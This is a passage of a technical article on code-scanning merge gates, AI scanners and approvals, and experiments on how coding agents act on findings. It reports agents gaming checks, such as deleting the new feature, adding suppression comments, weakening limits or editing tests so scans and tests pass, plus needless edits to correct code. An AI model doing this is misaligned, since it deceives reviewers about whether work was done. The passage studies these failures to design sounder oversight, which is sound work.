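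Pull requests from Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies, are exempt as well if the repository uses the default code scanning setup.

Anyone with write permission can dismiss a finding within the pull request. GitHub asks for a reason and offers an optional comment, which it adds to the finding's timeline. Dismissing a finding closes it, so a developer can clear a finding that blocks their own merge without involving anyone else. An agent using a developer's credentials may be able to do the same. A team that wants dismissals to count as evidence should require a comment and have someone other than the change's author read it.

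GitHub's newer merge rule for leaked passwords and keys checks the commits in a pull request, whereas its code scanning rule checks lines in the final diff. GitHub's *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026), which announced a public preview in September, says that a secret scan must have completed for the head commit and that no alert may be open for a secret the pull request's commits introduced. If an agent commits a database password and deletes it in its next commit, the final diff doesn't contain the password, but Git's history still does. The rule should block this merge until somebody resolves the alert, preferably by changing the password.

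### When the agent runs the scan

A merge gate scans the code after the agent has pushed it. Since October 2025, GitHub's own agent has also scanned its code before asking for review. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* lists four steps: the agent runs CodeQL on the new code, looks up new dependencies in a database of known vulnerabilities, searches for passwords and keys, and requests a review from Copilot code review, a separate AI reviewer. If any of these finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finishing the pull request.

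The agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, also runs the project's tests and linter (a checker for style and simple mistakes). GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* explains that repository administrators can switch off individual security and quality tools, for example when CodeQL takes too long. The dependency check looks only for malware and for vulnerabilities rated high or critical under CVSS, so a new library with a medium-rated flaw passes.

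In June 2026, GitHub extended the CodeQL, dependency and secret checks to agents from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* describes these checks as on by default. They cover agents that work inside a repository on GitHub. An agent on a developer's laptop gets similar checks only if somebody sets them up there.

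GitHub reported at that point that the checks had prevented "hundreds" of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since October 2025. It didn't say how many pull requests it had scanned, how many findings were false positives, or how many flaws people discovered later. The number therefore shows that agents write code that CodeQL and the other tools flag, but not how often they do so or how many flaws the tools miss. *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GitHub, using internal data, counted more than 200 million detected vulnerabilities from January through October 2026, but this far larger number has the same weakness.

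Scanning before review is a good idea even without better numbers, because the agent still has the task in its context, the repair takes up no one's time, and the reviewer reads a better first version. But the scan is difficult to use as evidence.

Suppose the agent writes the search endpoint with the vulnerable query, CodeQL flags it, and the agent switches to a parameterised query. The agent then opens the pull request with a summary of its work, which might include the sentence "Fixed a SQL injection issue found by CodeQL." The vulnerable version never reached the pull request, so the diff contains only the repaired query and a scan of the pull request reports no findings.

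A reviewer needs the original finding to check that a flaw was fixed. The finding shows the route from the web request to the query, so the reviewer can confirm that the new code breaks that route. Otherwise, the reviewer knows only that the scanner no longer reports the flaw. The agent may have repaired it, deleted the feature that contained it, or moved the query into a function that the scanner cannot follow (the next section covers experiments on how agents respond to findings).

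The number of attempts is also useful. A reviewer might skim a 30-line change that passed on the first scan but read it carefully if the agent needed six rounds to pass. Across many pull requests, the team could use the original findings to see which rules an agent keeps breaking and add relevant advice to the agent's instructions. The final scans can't show this, because they are clean for every agent that keeps going until it passes.

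GitHub keeps some of this information. The session log contains details of the analysis and the agent's actions, and each of the agent's commit messages links to it. GitHub also signs the commits, so a reviewer can tell that they came from Copilot and that nobody altered them afterwards. But opening and reading a log is less convenient than seeing a list of findings beside the diff. It would be better to save the SARIF file from every scan, including the failed attempts, where the agent can't edit it, and to include hashes of the scanned source files in each one.

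For some repositories, the agent's scan may be the only one. The self-checks need no extra licence, but code scanning on a private repository requires GitHub Code Security, a paid product. A company without it still gets the agent's repairs and summary, but has no code scanning rule to enforce them.

Even with a licence, the independent scan may come later than the agent's. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), Copilot is treated like an outside contributor to an open-source project. By default, workflows on its pull requests do not start until a person clicks a button, because a workflow may have access to passwords or other secrets that malicious code could steal. If the team runs its scanner in a workflow, the agent's own summary is the only report until someone approves the run. Since March 2026, administrators have been able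 to remove this step, which gives faster results but runs the agent's code before anyone has looked at it.

### Findings written by a model

CodeQL doesn't cover every language, so it couldn't report the injection if the shop's search endpoint were in PHP. GitHub now fills such gaps with AI Scan, which uses a model to look for vulnerabilities. It began as a public preview in July 2026 and became generally available for pull requests on 15 October. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) lists PHP, shell scripts, Dockerfiles and Terraform configuration among the covered languages.

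AI Scan runs when somebody opens a pull request and again after each new commit. Its findings appear beside CodeQL's with an "AI" label, and most come with a suggested fix. The findings cannot block a merge because, according to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, they don't fail the code scanning check and administrators cannot yet use them in rulesets.

The same flaw can therefore block a merge in Python but only produce a comment in PHP. A PHP team that wants to block merges needs another analyser that writes SARIF. The team can then upload the SARIF results and add the analyser to the ruleset as a required tool.

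A pull request with no AI findings may not have been scanned. AI Scan skips pull requests from Dependabot and from forks (copies of the repository that outsiders use to propose changes), and it produces no findings once the organisation has spent its monthly budget. A merge rule that treated "no AI findings" as a pass would therefore let unscanned changes through. If GitHub later lets AI findings block a merge, the rule will need to require a completed scan of the head commit, as the rule for secrets does.

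A second problem is that a model may not report the same findings each time it scans the same code. CodeQL applies fixed queries, so the same version with the same settings should give the same findings on the same code. GitHub contrasts language-model analysis with "deterministic engines" like CodeQL in its description of a related feature, Code Quality. It has not published how often AI Scan reproduces a finding when it rescans the same code.

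The closest information is about a version that scans whole repositories. GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (28 October 2026) describes an agent that explores the latest commit on the default branch, concentrates on the code most likely to be vulnerable, and stops after a fixed amount of time. On a rescan, it keeps existing findings open "if it detects them again". Because the agent chooses where to look and has limited time, two scans of the same commit may examine different files. If a finding is missing from a later scan, somebody may have fixed the flaw, or the agent may have examined other code instead.

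The effect on a gate is easy to calculate with invented numbers. Suppose a model detects a particular flaw in 80% of scans, and that each scan also has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about safe code. If the scans are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* scans misses the flaw is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

| Scans | At least one misses the flaw | At least one raises a false alarm |
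|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 49% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |

If the gate checks only the latest scan, an agent that keeps pushing small commits until the check passes has a 67% chance of getting the flaw through within five scans, without repairing it or intending to cheat. If the gate keeps every finding open until somebody resolves it, the flaw stays blocked once a scan has found it, but false alarms pile up. Repeated scans by one model probably make similar mistakes, so both columns would rise more slowly, but the tradeoff between the two designs would remain.

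For security flaws, keeping findings open is the safer design, provided that people can dismiss false alarms quickly. GitHub's repository scans take roughly this approach, since merging a fix doesn't close an AI finding and somebody has to start a new scan first. But the new scan could miss a flaw that is still there, so not finding the flaw again is weak evidence that it was fixed.

GitHub's *SARIF results exceed one or more limits* also warns about third-party tools whose rule names or file paths change between runs, because each change creates a new alert for an old problem. Once a repository reaches a million alerts, GitHub blocks all SARIF uploads to it, and only GitHub's support staff can delete the excess alerts. A team that connects its own model to code scanning should therefore give the model a fixed list of rule identifiers to choose from.

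Teams can also turn a model's finding into a test. If AI Scan reports an injection in a PHP endpoint, the agent or a developer can write a test that submits `' OR 1=1 --` as a search term and fails if the endpoint returns another customer's orders. The test gives the same result on every run and can block a merge, so the model only has to find the flaw once.

### Copilot's approval

A model's findings can't block a merge on GitHub, but since September 2026 a model's approval can help meet the requirements for one. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced two features in public preview. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, which does not count towards any merge requirement. If an administrator turns on approvals, Copilot can also submit an approval that counts towards the number the repository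 requires.

Copilot's approvals are off by default, and administrators can limit them to particular file paths. A new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's, so an agent can't get a harmless change approved and then add a harmful one under the same approval.

If a repository requires only one approval, Copilot's can be enough. Raising the requirement to two when turning the feature on would ensure that at least one person approves every change, but it would also remove most of the time saved. Limiting Copilot's approvals to certain paths is a more practical compromise. For example, the shop might let it approve changes to help pages but not to `shop/orders.py`.

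Approval needs the most care when Copilot also wrote the change. Since August 2026, Copilot code review has been able to respond to automatic review requests on pull requests from bots, including Copilot cloud agent (GitHub, 2026). Under GitHub's safeguards for that agent, it can't approve or merge a pull request, the person who requested the work can't approve it either, and a human must review and merge the result. It is less clear whether an approval from Copilot code review can satisfy the approval count on such a pull request. If it can, a person might merge the change with little review of their own, so an administrator should test this before turning the feature on.

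A second model, or the same model with fresh instructions, can still catch mistakes the first one made. In the invoice example, an AI reviewer that reads the diff might notice the deleted call to `require_month`, which the merge rule would miss. But an approval is much vaguer than a scan result. It doesn't list the rules the reviewer applied, and another review of the same code might reach a different conclusion. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), "balanced" reviews now use three models, with another to combine their findings, and Copilot can switch to a different model when the preferred one is unavailable. Using several models may reduce missed flaws, but the announcement gives no error rates. On later reviews of the same pull request, findings unrelated to the latest changes are first collapsed and then hidden, so a reviewer who joins late should look at the earlier reviews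 too.

The same update added fields to GitHub's API that identify Copilot's reviews and comments. A team could use them to count the changes merged on Copilot's approval alone and compare how often it later had to revert or repair those changes with how often it did so for others. It would be sensible to require this comparison before letting Copilot approve changes to more of the code. The comparison only works if agents' approvals appear under their own names, which does not always happen when an agent uses a person's account.

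Anthropic offers a similar feature for GitHub repositories. In *Claude Approvals*, a policy file sets how many people must approve changes to each path and where Claude may approve. When several rules apply to a pull request, the strictest one takes effect. The check reads the policy from the default branch, so an agent cannot loosen the policy for a pull request by editing the file in that same pull request.

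## Agents that act on findings: two repair experiments

Suppose ExampleScan reports the injection in the shop's search endpoint, the agent pushes another commit, and the finding disappears. The agent may have switched to a parameterised query, deleted the endpoint, or added a comment that silences the rule. A merge gate that only counts open findings would let all three commits through. Two experiments, from 2025 and 2026, gave agents findings to act on and then examined how the agents changed the code.

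### Planted defects in ten projects

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) opened 30 pull requests on copies of ten widely used open-source projects in C++, Rust, Python, TypeScript and Java. Each pull request adds a small feature in the project's own style. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 of them and left the other five correct. A few defects are visible from the code alone, such as a renamed function whose existing callers still use the old name. Most break project-specific rules, and tests usually miss these violations. For example, a data-layer module imports a web route, or a new command lacks the test that the project requires.

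Three Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5 (the smallest), Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 (the largest), attempted the repairs in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each model worked on every pull request five times without help, when it was told to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems. In another five runs, it was told to fix the findings of CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding gave the location of the violation and the goal of the repair but no patch, and the agent got a second attempt if findings remained.

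A scoring program, independent of the checker, then searched each final commit for the planted defects. Because the program reads the code without building it, Wynter also built almost all of the commits it scored as repaired and checked that the new feature was still there. By this stricter measure, Haiku's repair rate was 69% with findings and 26% without them, Sonnet's was 90% and 46%, and Fable's was 93% and 45%. Each rate is based on 125 runs, but five runs on the same pull request are not independent, so the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for Haiku's gain of 43 percentage points runs from 23 to 62.

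Most of the gain came on rules that the code doesn't reveal. On defects visible from the code, the models succeeded in 14 or 15 of 15 runs without findings. On layering and process rules, they succeeded in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs without findings, compared with 35 to 45 with them (these counts are from the scoring program, before the build). The models could repair most violations once a finding pointed to them. Sonnet with findings succeeded in twice as many runs as Fable alone, and cost $0.17 per change instead of $0.91.

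Wynter works for CodeAssure Labs, which develops the checker, and parts of the design favour the checker. Its configuration contained each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects break, whereas a real project's list is likely to have gaps. The agents with findings also had a narrower task and a possible second attempt, so the gains of 43 to 48 points come from the whole workflow, not the findings alone. However, Wynter wrote the defects and their scoring rules before any agent ran, and published the outcome of every run. Outsiders can recompute the statistics but can't judge the repairs for themselves, because the diffs and scoring rules are available only under a confidentiality agreement.

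### Deleting the feature

Working alone, Fable removed the new feature in 44 of its 125 runs on defective pull requests. Sonnet did so in 31 and Haiku in 13. The planted defect usually sat in a file that the pull request had added, and the agent was told to fix whatever problems the pull request introduced. Deleting the file literally satisfies that instruction. For example, deleting a data-layer module that imports a web route also removes the import.

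All of these runs count as successes if the only criterion is that the defect is gone. By that criterion, Fable alone scores 80%, although it repaired the code in only 45% of its runs. It also ranks above Sonnet (72%), although Sonnet repaired slightly more. A merge gate that checks only for open findings applies the same criterion.

A reviewer can easily overlook such a deletion. If an agent adds a file in one commit and deletes it in the next, the pull request's final diff doesn't show the file. The reviewer would have to notice that something promised in the description is missing.

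Repair programs were passing tests by removing functionality long before language models. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined GenProg, which searched for edits that made a program pass its tests. Of the 110 GenProg patches that actually passed, 104 were equivalent to removing a single piece of functionality, for example by deleting a block or inserting an early return. Some of the acceptance tests checked only that the program exited with code 0. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects, compared with GenProg's 18.

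In other settings, however, agents keep code that developers delete. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' patches with the developers' own on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. Even on tasks that all five models solved, their patches kept about 28% to 35% of the code that the developers had deleted. In 29% of all passing patches, the model left the old logic in place and added a condition to bypass it.

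The difference probably comes from the task. In SWE-bench, the code is old and the agent has to change how it behaves to resolve a bug report. In Wynter's pull requests, the code is new and the agent has to remove a problem. An agent that preserves old code in one repository may therefore still delete its own new feature in another. Forbidding deletion outright would rule out the right repair for some findings, such as one about dead code.

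### With the deletion check off

CodeAssure has a separate check that reports a finding when a file that the pull request added disappears. To measure its effect, Wynter repeated the runs with this check turned off and everything else the same. The table gives the number of runs out of 125 in which the agent produced a repair that passed the build and feature check, and the number in which it removed the feature:

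| Model | Alone | Findings, deletion check off | Findings, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 32 repaired, 13 removed | 67 repaired, 19 removed | 86 repaired, 7 removed |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57 repaired, 31 removed | 87 repaired, 29 removed | 113 repaired, 2 removed |
| Fable 5.1 | 56 repaired, 44 removed | 106 repaired, 17 removed | 116 repaired, 0 removed |

Each model achieved more than half of its gain without the deletion check. But with ordinary findings alone, the two smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku, still often removed features. Sonnet's removals barely fell and Haiku's rose, while Fable's fell from 44 to 17. With the check on, removals almost stopped, and most of the runs that had ended in removals became repairs.

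The extra repairs are statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet, but Fable's could be due to chance, partly because nine of its rewrites in one project don't compile. Keeping the check on raised the cost per change by 13% to 42% because agents needed the second attempt more often.

The check looks only for missing or emptied files, so an agent can still remove a feature from a file that survives. Across all workflows, the scoring program had counted 851 runs as repaired, and the build and feature check rejected 75 of them. In 21 of the 75, all in Python, the agent had deleted a validator (code that checks data before the program accepts it) because the validator needed a forbidden import. The file was still there, but nothing validated the data any more. The shop's search endpoint is in `shop/orders.py`, which existed before the change, so an agent could delete all six lines of the endpoint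 without triggering this kind of check.

Another 50 of the rejected repairs, all in Rust and C++, didn't compile, and four contained stubs instead of working code. The agents had no compiler in this experiment, so agents that can build the project and read the errors would presumably leave fewer broken repairs.

Wynter didn't run the projects' tests, reasoning that most of the planted features are small and have no observable behaviour to test. The rates of 69% to 93% therefore count repairs that compile and keep the feature, some of which may still behave incorrectly.

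### Findings mistaken for a complete list

Findings can also lead an agent to do less than it would have done without them. One of the Python pull requests added a required parameter to a shared function but did not add it to four existing calls. Each of those calls fails when it runs. CodeAssure reported only one of the four.

In four of its five runs with findings, Haiku corrected the reported call and stopped. The checker then reported nothing more, so each of these runs ended with three broken calls and no open findings. Without findings, Haiku repaired the defect every time, either by correcting all four calls or by giving the parameter a default value, which repairs all four with one edit to the function. Sonnet and Fable chose the default value in every run, with or without findings.

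Pylint, a free Python linter, reported all four missing calls. CodeAssure's first report covered only some of the affected lines for 7 of the 31 planted defects, including the broken calls. After the experiment, the company changed the checker so that it now reports every broken call in this pull request.

The way a tool stores its findings could cause the same failure. GitHub reads only the first location of a SARIF result, so if a tool put all four calls into a single result, an agent that gets its findings from GitHub might see only one call to correct.

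Wynter suggests telling the agent to look for related problems beyond the findings. That seems right, particularly for small models, but the results on correct code suggest that it gives up some of the benefit of a short, specific task.

### Changes with nothing to fix

On the five correct pull requests, agents working alone changed code in 66 of 75 runs. Haiku edited code in 16 of its 25 runs and Sonnet in all 25. Fable edited code in 20 runs and deleted the correct feature in the other five. With CodeAssure, which reported nothing to act on, the agents edited no code in any of their 75 runs.

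The checker may not be the cause of this difference, because the instructions also differed. Agents working alone were told to review a change and fix its problems, which implies that it has some. Agents with the checker were told to fix a list of findings, and the list was empty. Wynter didn't test both groups with the same instructions.

Another experiment suggests that the wording of an agent's instructions matters a great deal. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports about bugs that the code no longer contained. The agents made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases. When the instructions asked them to reproduce the bug first and allowed them to leave the code alone, the share of runs with needless edits fell from 35% to 19.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 39.5% to 11.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Asking them only to reproduce the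 bug didn't help, so the explicit permission to do nothing seems to have made the difference.

That permission also made agents more likely to leave faulty code alone. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on 150 tasks in which somebody had already applied a wrong or partial fix. Under the same instructions, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code unchanged in 81% of these tasks, up from 71%, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 94%, up from 77%. An empty list of findings may have a similar effect, keeping an agent from changing correct code but also from fixing problems the checker missed.

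### Nine free analysers with default settings

Wynter also ran nine free tools on the pull requests, without any agent. Together they found 8 of the 31 defects, while CodeAssure found all 31, at least in part.

| Tool | Defects in languages it analyses | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Rust build with Clippy | 10 | 6 |
| Semgrep | 31 | 2 |
| Pylint | 7 | 1 |
| SonarQube Community | 9 | 1 |
| Ruff | 7 | 0 |
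| ESLint | 1 | 0 |
| clang-tidy | 12 | 0 |
| Cppcheck | 12 | 0 |
| PMD | 1 | 0 |

The detections add up to more than eight because some tools found the same defect. Wynter counted a detection if a tool reported something within three lines of the defect (or anywhere in the file, for a missing test), and then checked the matches by hand.

The 31 to 8 result measures the value of giving a tool the right rules, as Wynter also concludes. It does not rank the tools' quality. Most of the planted defects break rules that exist in only one project. CodeAssure's configuration contained those rules, while the other tools ran with their default or standard ones. No general-purpose analyser has a default rule against raw threads in a particular database's storage layer, for example, because threads are fine in most programs. The next section covers how often analysers detect ordinary security flaws.

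A team can close much of this gap without buying anything. Semgrep and SonarQube accept custom rules, although somebody has to write them. Some rules can go into the build, which explains why the Rust build did best. Three of the planted dependencies between Rust packages form a cycle, and a Rust build fails if it contains one. Tock, an operating system for small devices, has settings that make the compiler reject unsafe code. A rule in the build settings also applies to every agent and person who compiles the project, whichever scanner they use.

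Wynter used GitHub's Copilot code review with its default settings and got results similar to those from the analysers. When agents received Copilot's comments, their repairs passed the build check in 32% of runs for Haiku and 46% for Sonnet, close to what the two models achieved alone. Copilot also accepts custom instructions, which Wynter didn't try. Anyone choosing between these products for project rules should first ask where the list of rules will come from.

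### CodeCureAgent: a fix has to pass three checks

*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) presents an agent whose changes must pass more than a scanner's checks. The experiment used 1,000 SonarQube warnings from 106 Java projects. Most concern "code smells", meaning code that works but is untidy or fragile, and only about 3% concern security. The agent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, first decides whether each warning is justified. If it is, the agent tries to repair the code; otherwise it silences the warning, usually with a `NOSONAR` comment on the line.

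Either edit has to pass three checks in order:

1. The project builds.
2. A new scan no longer reports the warning and reports no new ones.
3. The project's tests pass.

If a check fails, the agent receives the error and tries again. In one project, SonarQube warned that the program unpacked archives without a limit, so a small malicious file could expand until it filled the machine. The agent added limits on the size and the compression ratio. Its first attempts didn't compile. The next one compiled but repeated a piece of text often enough to trigger a new warning. After the agent fixed that, two tests failed because their archives exceeded the new compression limit, so it raised the limit until they passed.

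Each check caught a real mistake, but none could show whether the final limit still stops a malicious archive, because no test included one.

Edits for 968 of the 1,000 warnings passed all three checks. Joos and colleagues then removed checks to see what each one contributed:

| Checks applied | Edits that would pass all three | False accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Build, scan and tests | 968 | None, by definition |
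| Build and scan | 961 | 9 |
| Build only | 861 | 123 |
| None | 751 | 249 |

Dropping the tests let through only nine bad edits, and dropping the scan as well raised the number to 123. The table doesn't support the conclusion that the scan matters far more than the tests, or that a clean scan is strong evidence.

A "false accept" here is an edit that the reduced set of checks accepts but the full set would reject. Suppose an agent renames a variable, and the project still builds and passes its tests, but the warning remains. If the reduced set omits the scan, this edit counts as a false accept because the scan would have found the warning, even though the program is no worse than before. Since the agent's task was to remove warnings, a check for remaining warnings naturally catches many of its failures. It is unclear how many of the 123 edits damaged the program.

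The figure of nine false accepts without tests also depends on the setting. Most of the warnings needed small edits to working code, and a test suite can only catch faults in behaviour it covers. Tests will probably matter more for a team whose agents add features, as in Wynter's experiment.

By this definition, the full set of checks can't make mistakes. To find its actual mistakes, one of the researchers inspected the results for 291 warnings, one for each rule in the sample, and judged 251 (86%) to be correct from start to finish. The figure would be more reliable if a second person had also inspected the results.

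The most serious errors came from silenced warnings. The agent classed 304 of the 1,000 warnings as false alarms. The inspection covered 100 of those and found that 19 were justified. Only one of the 304 attempts to silence a warning failed the three checks, so at least 18 justified warnings disappeared with a successful build, a clean scan and passing tests. The build and tests could not catch these errors because a comment doesn't change what the program does, and the scan left out the warnings because the comments suppressed them. SARIF has fields that would keep such findings visible as suppressed, if the tool fills them in and somebody reads them.

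The tests have a weak point too, because the agent may edit a failing test if it decides the test is wrong. One such edit was justified, because the agent had corrected a program's Windows line endings and a test that simulates Windows still checked for the old ones. But the agent could also weaken a test that had caught a real mistake, and the third check would then pass. Changes to existing tests therefore deserve human review even when the rest of the diff doesn't.

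### When a finding disappears

Findings also disappear for unrelated reasons when people write the code. Researchers who study false alarms have often assumed that developers fixed any warning that vanished from a project's history. *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings* (2022) followed 3,451 warnings in four projects and sorted them by hand. Developers had fixed 4% of them and 33% had vanished for other reasons, so only about one in nine of the vanished warnings had been fixed. The share was higher in *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* (2022), where human annotators examined 1,357 closed warnings and judged that developers had acted on 660, or about half.

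An agent instructed to clear a finding deliberately targets it, so its share of real fixes should be higher. But the agent is then also working to satisfy the scanner, so the scanner is no longer an independent measure.

In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) gave analysers' alerts to three models in several ways, then judged the resulting programs by means other than the analysers. On one set of 73 Python tasks, the share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons with the unguided model. The share that worked and were judged secure by a language model rose significantly in only two. That judge agreed with each of two human experts on just under three quarters of a sample, and the experts agreed with each other even less often. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the judge's errors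 alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 12 and two.

In another set of tasks, the specification required each server to accept connections from outside its own machine, which one of the analyser's rules warns against. Although the prompt gave the task priority over the alert, the models followed the alert in 79 of 83 cases, usually producing a server that nobody could reach. This removed the alert and also reduced the number of successful attacks, since attackers couldn't reach the server either. Only a test of the required function shows that the program is now useless.

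A disappeared finding is therefore evidence that one tool, with one configuration, no longer reports one problem. For the injection in the search endpoint, the agent could have brought this about in several ways, and each calls for a different check:

| What the agent did | A check that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Deleted the endpoint | The test that searches for "kettle" and expects the kettle order |
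| Added a suppression comment | A comparison of suppressions before and after, with a person's approval for each new one |
| Turned off the rule | A scan with settings from the protected branch, which the agent can't edit |
| Moved the query to code that the scanner can't follow | A test that submits `' OR 1=1 --` and expects no other customer's orders |
| Repaired this query but not a similar one elsewhere | A search for the same pattern, or a second analyser |
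| Broke another part of the shop | A build and the existing tests, without the agent's edits to them |

Most of these checks take little compute, and a server can run nearly all of them on every commit. The tests provide the strongest evidence because they examine what the program does, and they are most useful if the agent has not seen them. *P2Patch*, a repair system for known vulnerabilities, shows why by attacking its own patches after they pass validation. *P2Patch* (2026) reports that these attacks got past an accepted patch in 41% of runs across 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs. If the agent's repair has only been tested against `' OR 1=1 --`, the reviewer should try a different string.

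## What a clean scan shows: security benchmarks of agent-written code

Suppose that agents propose 1,000 changes to the web shop and that 50 of them contain a security flaw. ExampleScan flags 30 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 sound changes, so 24% of the 125 flagged changes are flawed. The other 875 changes get a clean scan, and 20 of them are flawed, so a clean scan lowers the risk of a flaw from 5% to 2.3%.

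This scan roughly halves the risk for the changes it passes. The size of the drop depends on the tool's recall, or detection rate (here 60%), and on its false alarm rate (the share of sound changes that it flags, here 10%):

odds of a flaw after a clean scan = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false alarm rate)

If the false alarm rate stays at 10% and the detection rate varies, the results are:

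| Detection rate | Flawed share of flagged changes | Flawed share of clean changes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 24% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 14% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.0% |

In the last row, the tool flags flawed and sound changes equally often, so a clean scan provides no evidence that a change is sound. The tool still produces 100 findings and 900 clean scans, and the team can't tell from these totals which row applies. To find out, the team would have to run the tool on code with known flaws.

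### How many known flaws scanners detect

Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, collected 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 fixed snapshots of code from 1,116 C and C++ projects. They ran three releases of CodeQL, three releases of Infer (an open-source analyser) and one version of Semgrep on them. A snapshot counted as flagged if the tool reported a relevant problem anywhere in the files that the security fix changed. The last column below applies the formula to a starting risk of 5%:

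| Tool | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Fixed snapshots flagged | Risk after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| CodeQL, 2024 release | 13.1% | 13.0% | 5.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% | 5.0% |
| Infer 1.1 | 3.6% | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| Infer 1.2 | 10.2% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Infer 1.3 | 8.5% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% | 5.1% |

Only Infer 1.2 separates vulnerable snapshots from fixed ones, and not by much. CodeQL flagged nearly three times as many vulnerable snapshots in 2026 as in 2021, but its flags on fixed snapshots rose just as fast. Semgrep's high flag rate comes mostly from one generic rule, which produced 63% of its findings. Every Semgrep run reported success, but parser errors or timeouts affected 79% of the cases, so many of its clean results come from partial scans.

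The comparison is harsh in counting unrelated findings in the same file, which show up both before and after a fix because the fix often changes only a few lines. A merge gate that counts only new findings would ignore most of these. But even if CodeQL kept its 20.7% detection rate and never raised a false alarm, a clean scan would lower the risk only from 5% to 4.0%.

The true detection rate may be even lower, because a tool can flag a vulnerable file for the wrong reason. Tang and colleagues inspected the findings behind some of the largest drops in the tools' scores. Only 6 of 39 CodeQL findings and 2 of 620 Infer findings touched a line that the fix changed. These were extreme cases, so the proportions may not hold for the full collection.

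Results for other languages are similar or somewhat better. In *QLCoder* (2025), CodeQL found 20% of a set of known Java vulnerabilities. In *QLPro* (2025), CodeQL's official rules found 24 vulnerabilities (39%) in another Java set, while a system that added rules written by a language model found 41 vulnerabilities. *QLPro* attributes several of the misses to the official rules' overly general definitions of sources and sinks, which taint tracking depends on.

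*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) tested 15 scanners on 26 deliberately vulnerable Python web applications with 676 labelled flaws and 120 labelled traps, which are pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. Its main score, F3, combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 10PR/(9P + R), which gives recall much more weight. Semgrep scored 17.7 out of 100, the highest of the three rule-based tools. That score means it found between 16% and 20% of the flaws, unless more than nine in ten of its findings were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.7, and Pellew and Raza's own product scored 73.0. They published their labels and the scanners' output, so others can check the result, but a vendor's benchmark that its own product wins deserves some caution.

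These rates all probably understate how well scanners do on new code. Flaws that a scanner catches easily tend to get fixed before release, so databases of known vulnerabilities largely contain flaws that got past whatever checks the project had.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) avoids this problem by using newly generated code. People judged 39% of the samples to be vulnerable to the weakness that each task was designed to test. CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable samples and Semgrep caught 54%. From the published rates, a clean CodeQL result would lower the risk from 39% to about a third, and a clean Semgrep result would lower it to about 30%, which is still too high to justify merging on the basis of a clean scan.

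### SecureVibeBench: tests, an exploit and a scanner

In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how often agents write such flaws by putting the agents in the position of programmers who had introduced real vulnerabilities. They started with 4,993 vulnerabilities in open-source C and C++ projects and searched for the commit that had introduced each one. To confirm a candidate, they ran an exploit (a program that triggers the flaw) on the code before and after the commit. This left 254 vulnerabilities, which further filtering reduced to 105 tasks from 41 projects.

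For each task, the agent receives the repository as it was just before the vulnerable commit, along with a description of the requested change. The description is about 200 words long and doesn't mention security. Three checks then judge the agent's patch:

1. The project's tests, 434 per task on average, must give the same results as they do for the human programmer's patch.
2. The exploit for the historical vulnerability must fail.
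3. Semgrep, with more than 2,400 rules, must report no new findings.

The best pair of agent and model was SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its patches were correct in 46.7% of the 105 tasks and both correct and secure in 23.8% (25 tasks), so about half of its working patches failed a security check. Across all 15 pairs, patches were both correct and secure in an average of 11.6% of tasks.

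The tests rejected more patches than the other two checks combined. For the best pair, 53.3% of patches didn't compile, behaved wrongly or were missing. Neither an exploit aimed at one flaw nor a security scanner can detect most of these failures.

The exploit exposed flaws in patches that passed the tests. One task, in a library that reads raw camera images, was to keep computed values within the range of an integer type. Another agent, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised values that were too low but only added an assertion for values that were too high. An assertion stops a program when its condition is false, so a malicious input could crash the program. A different agent limited the values at both ends, and the exploit failed against its patch.

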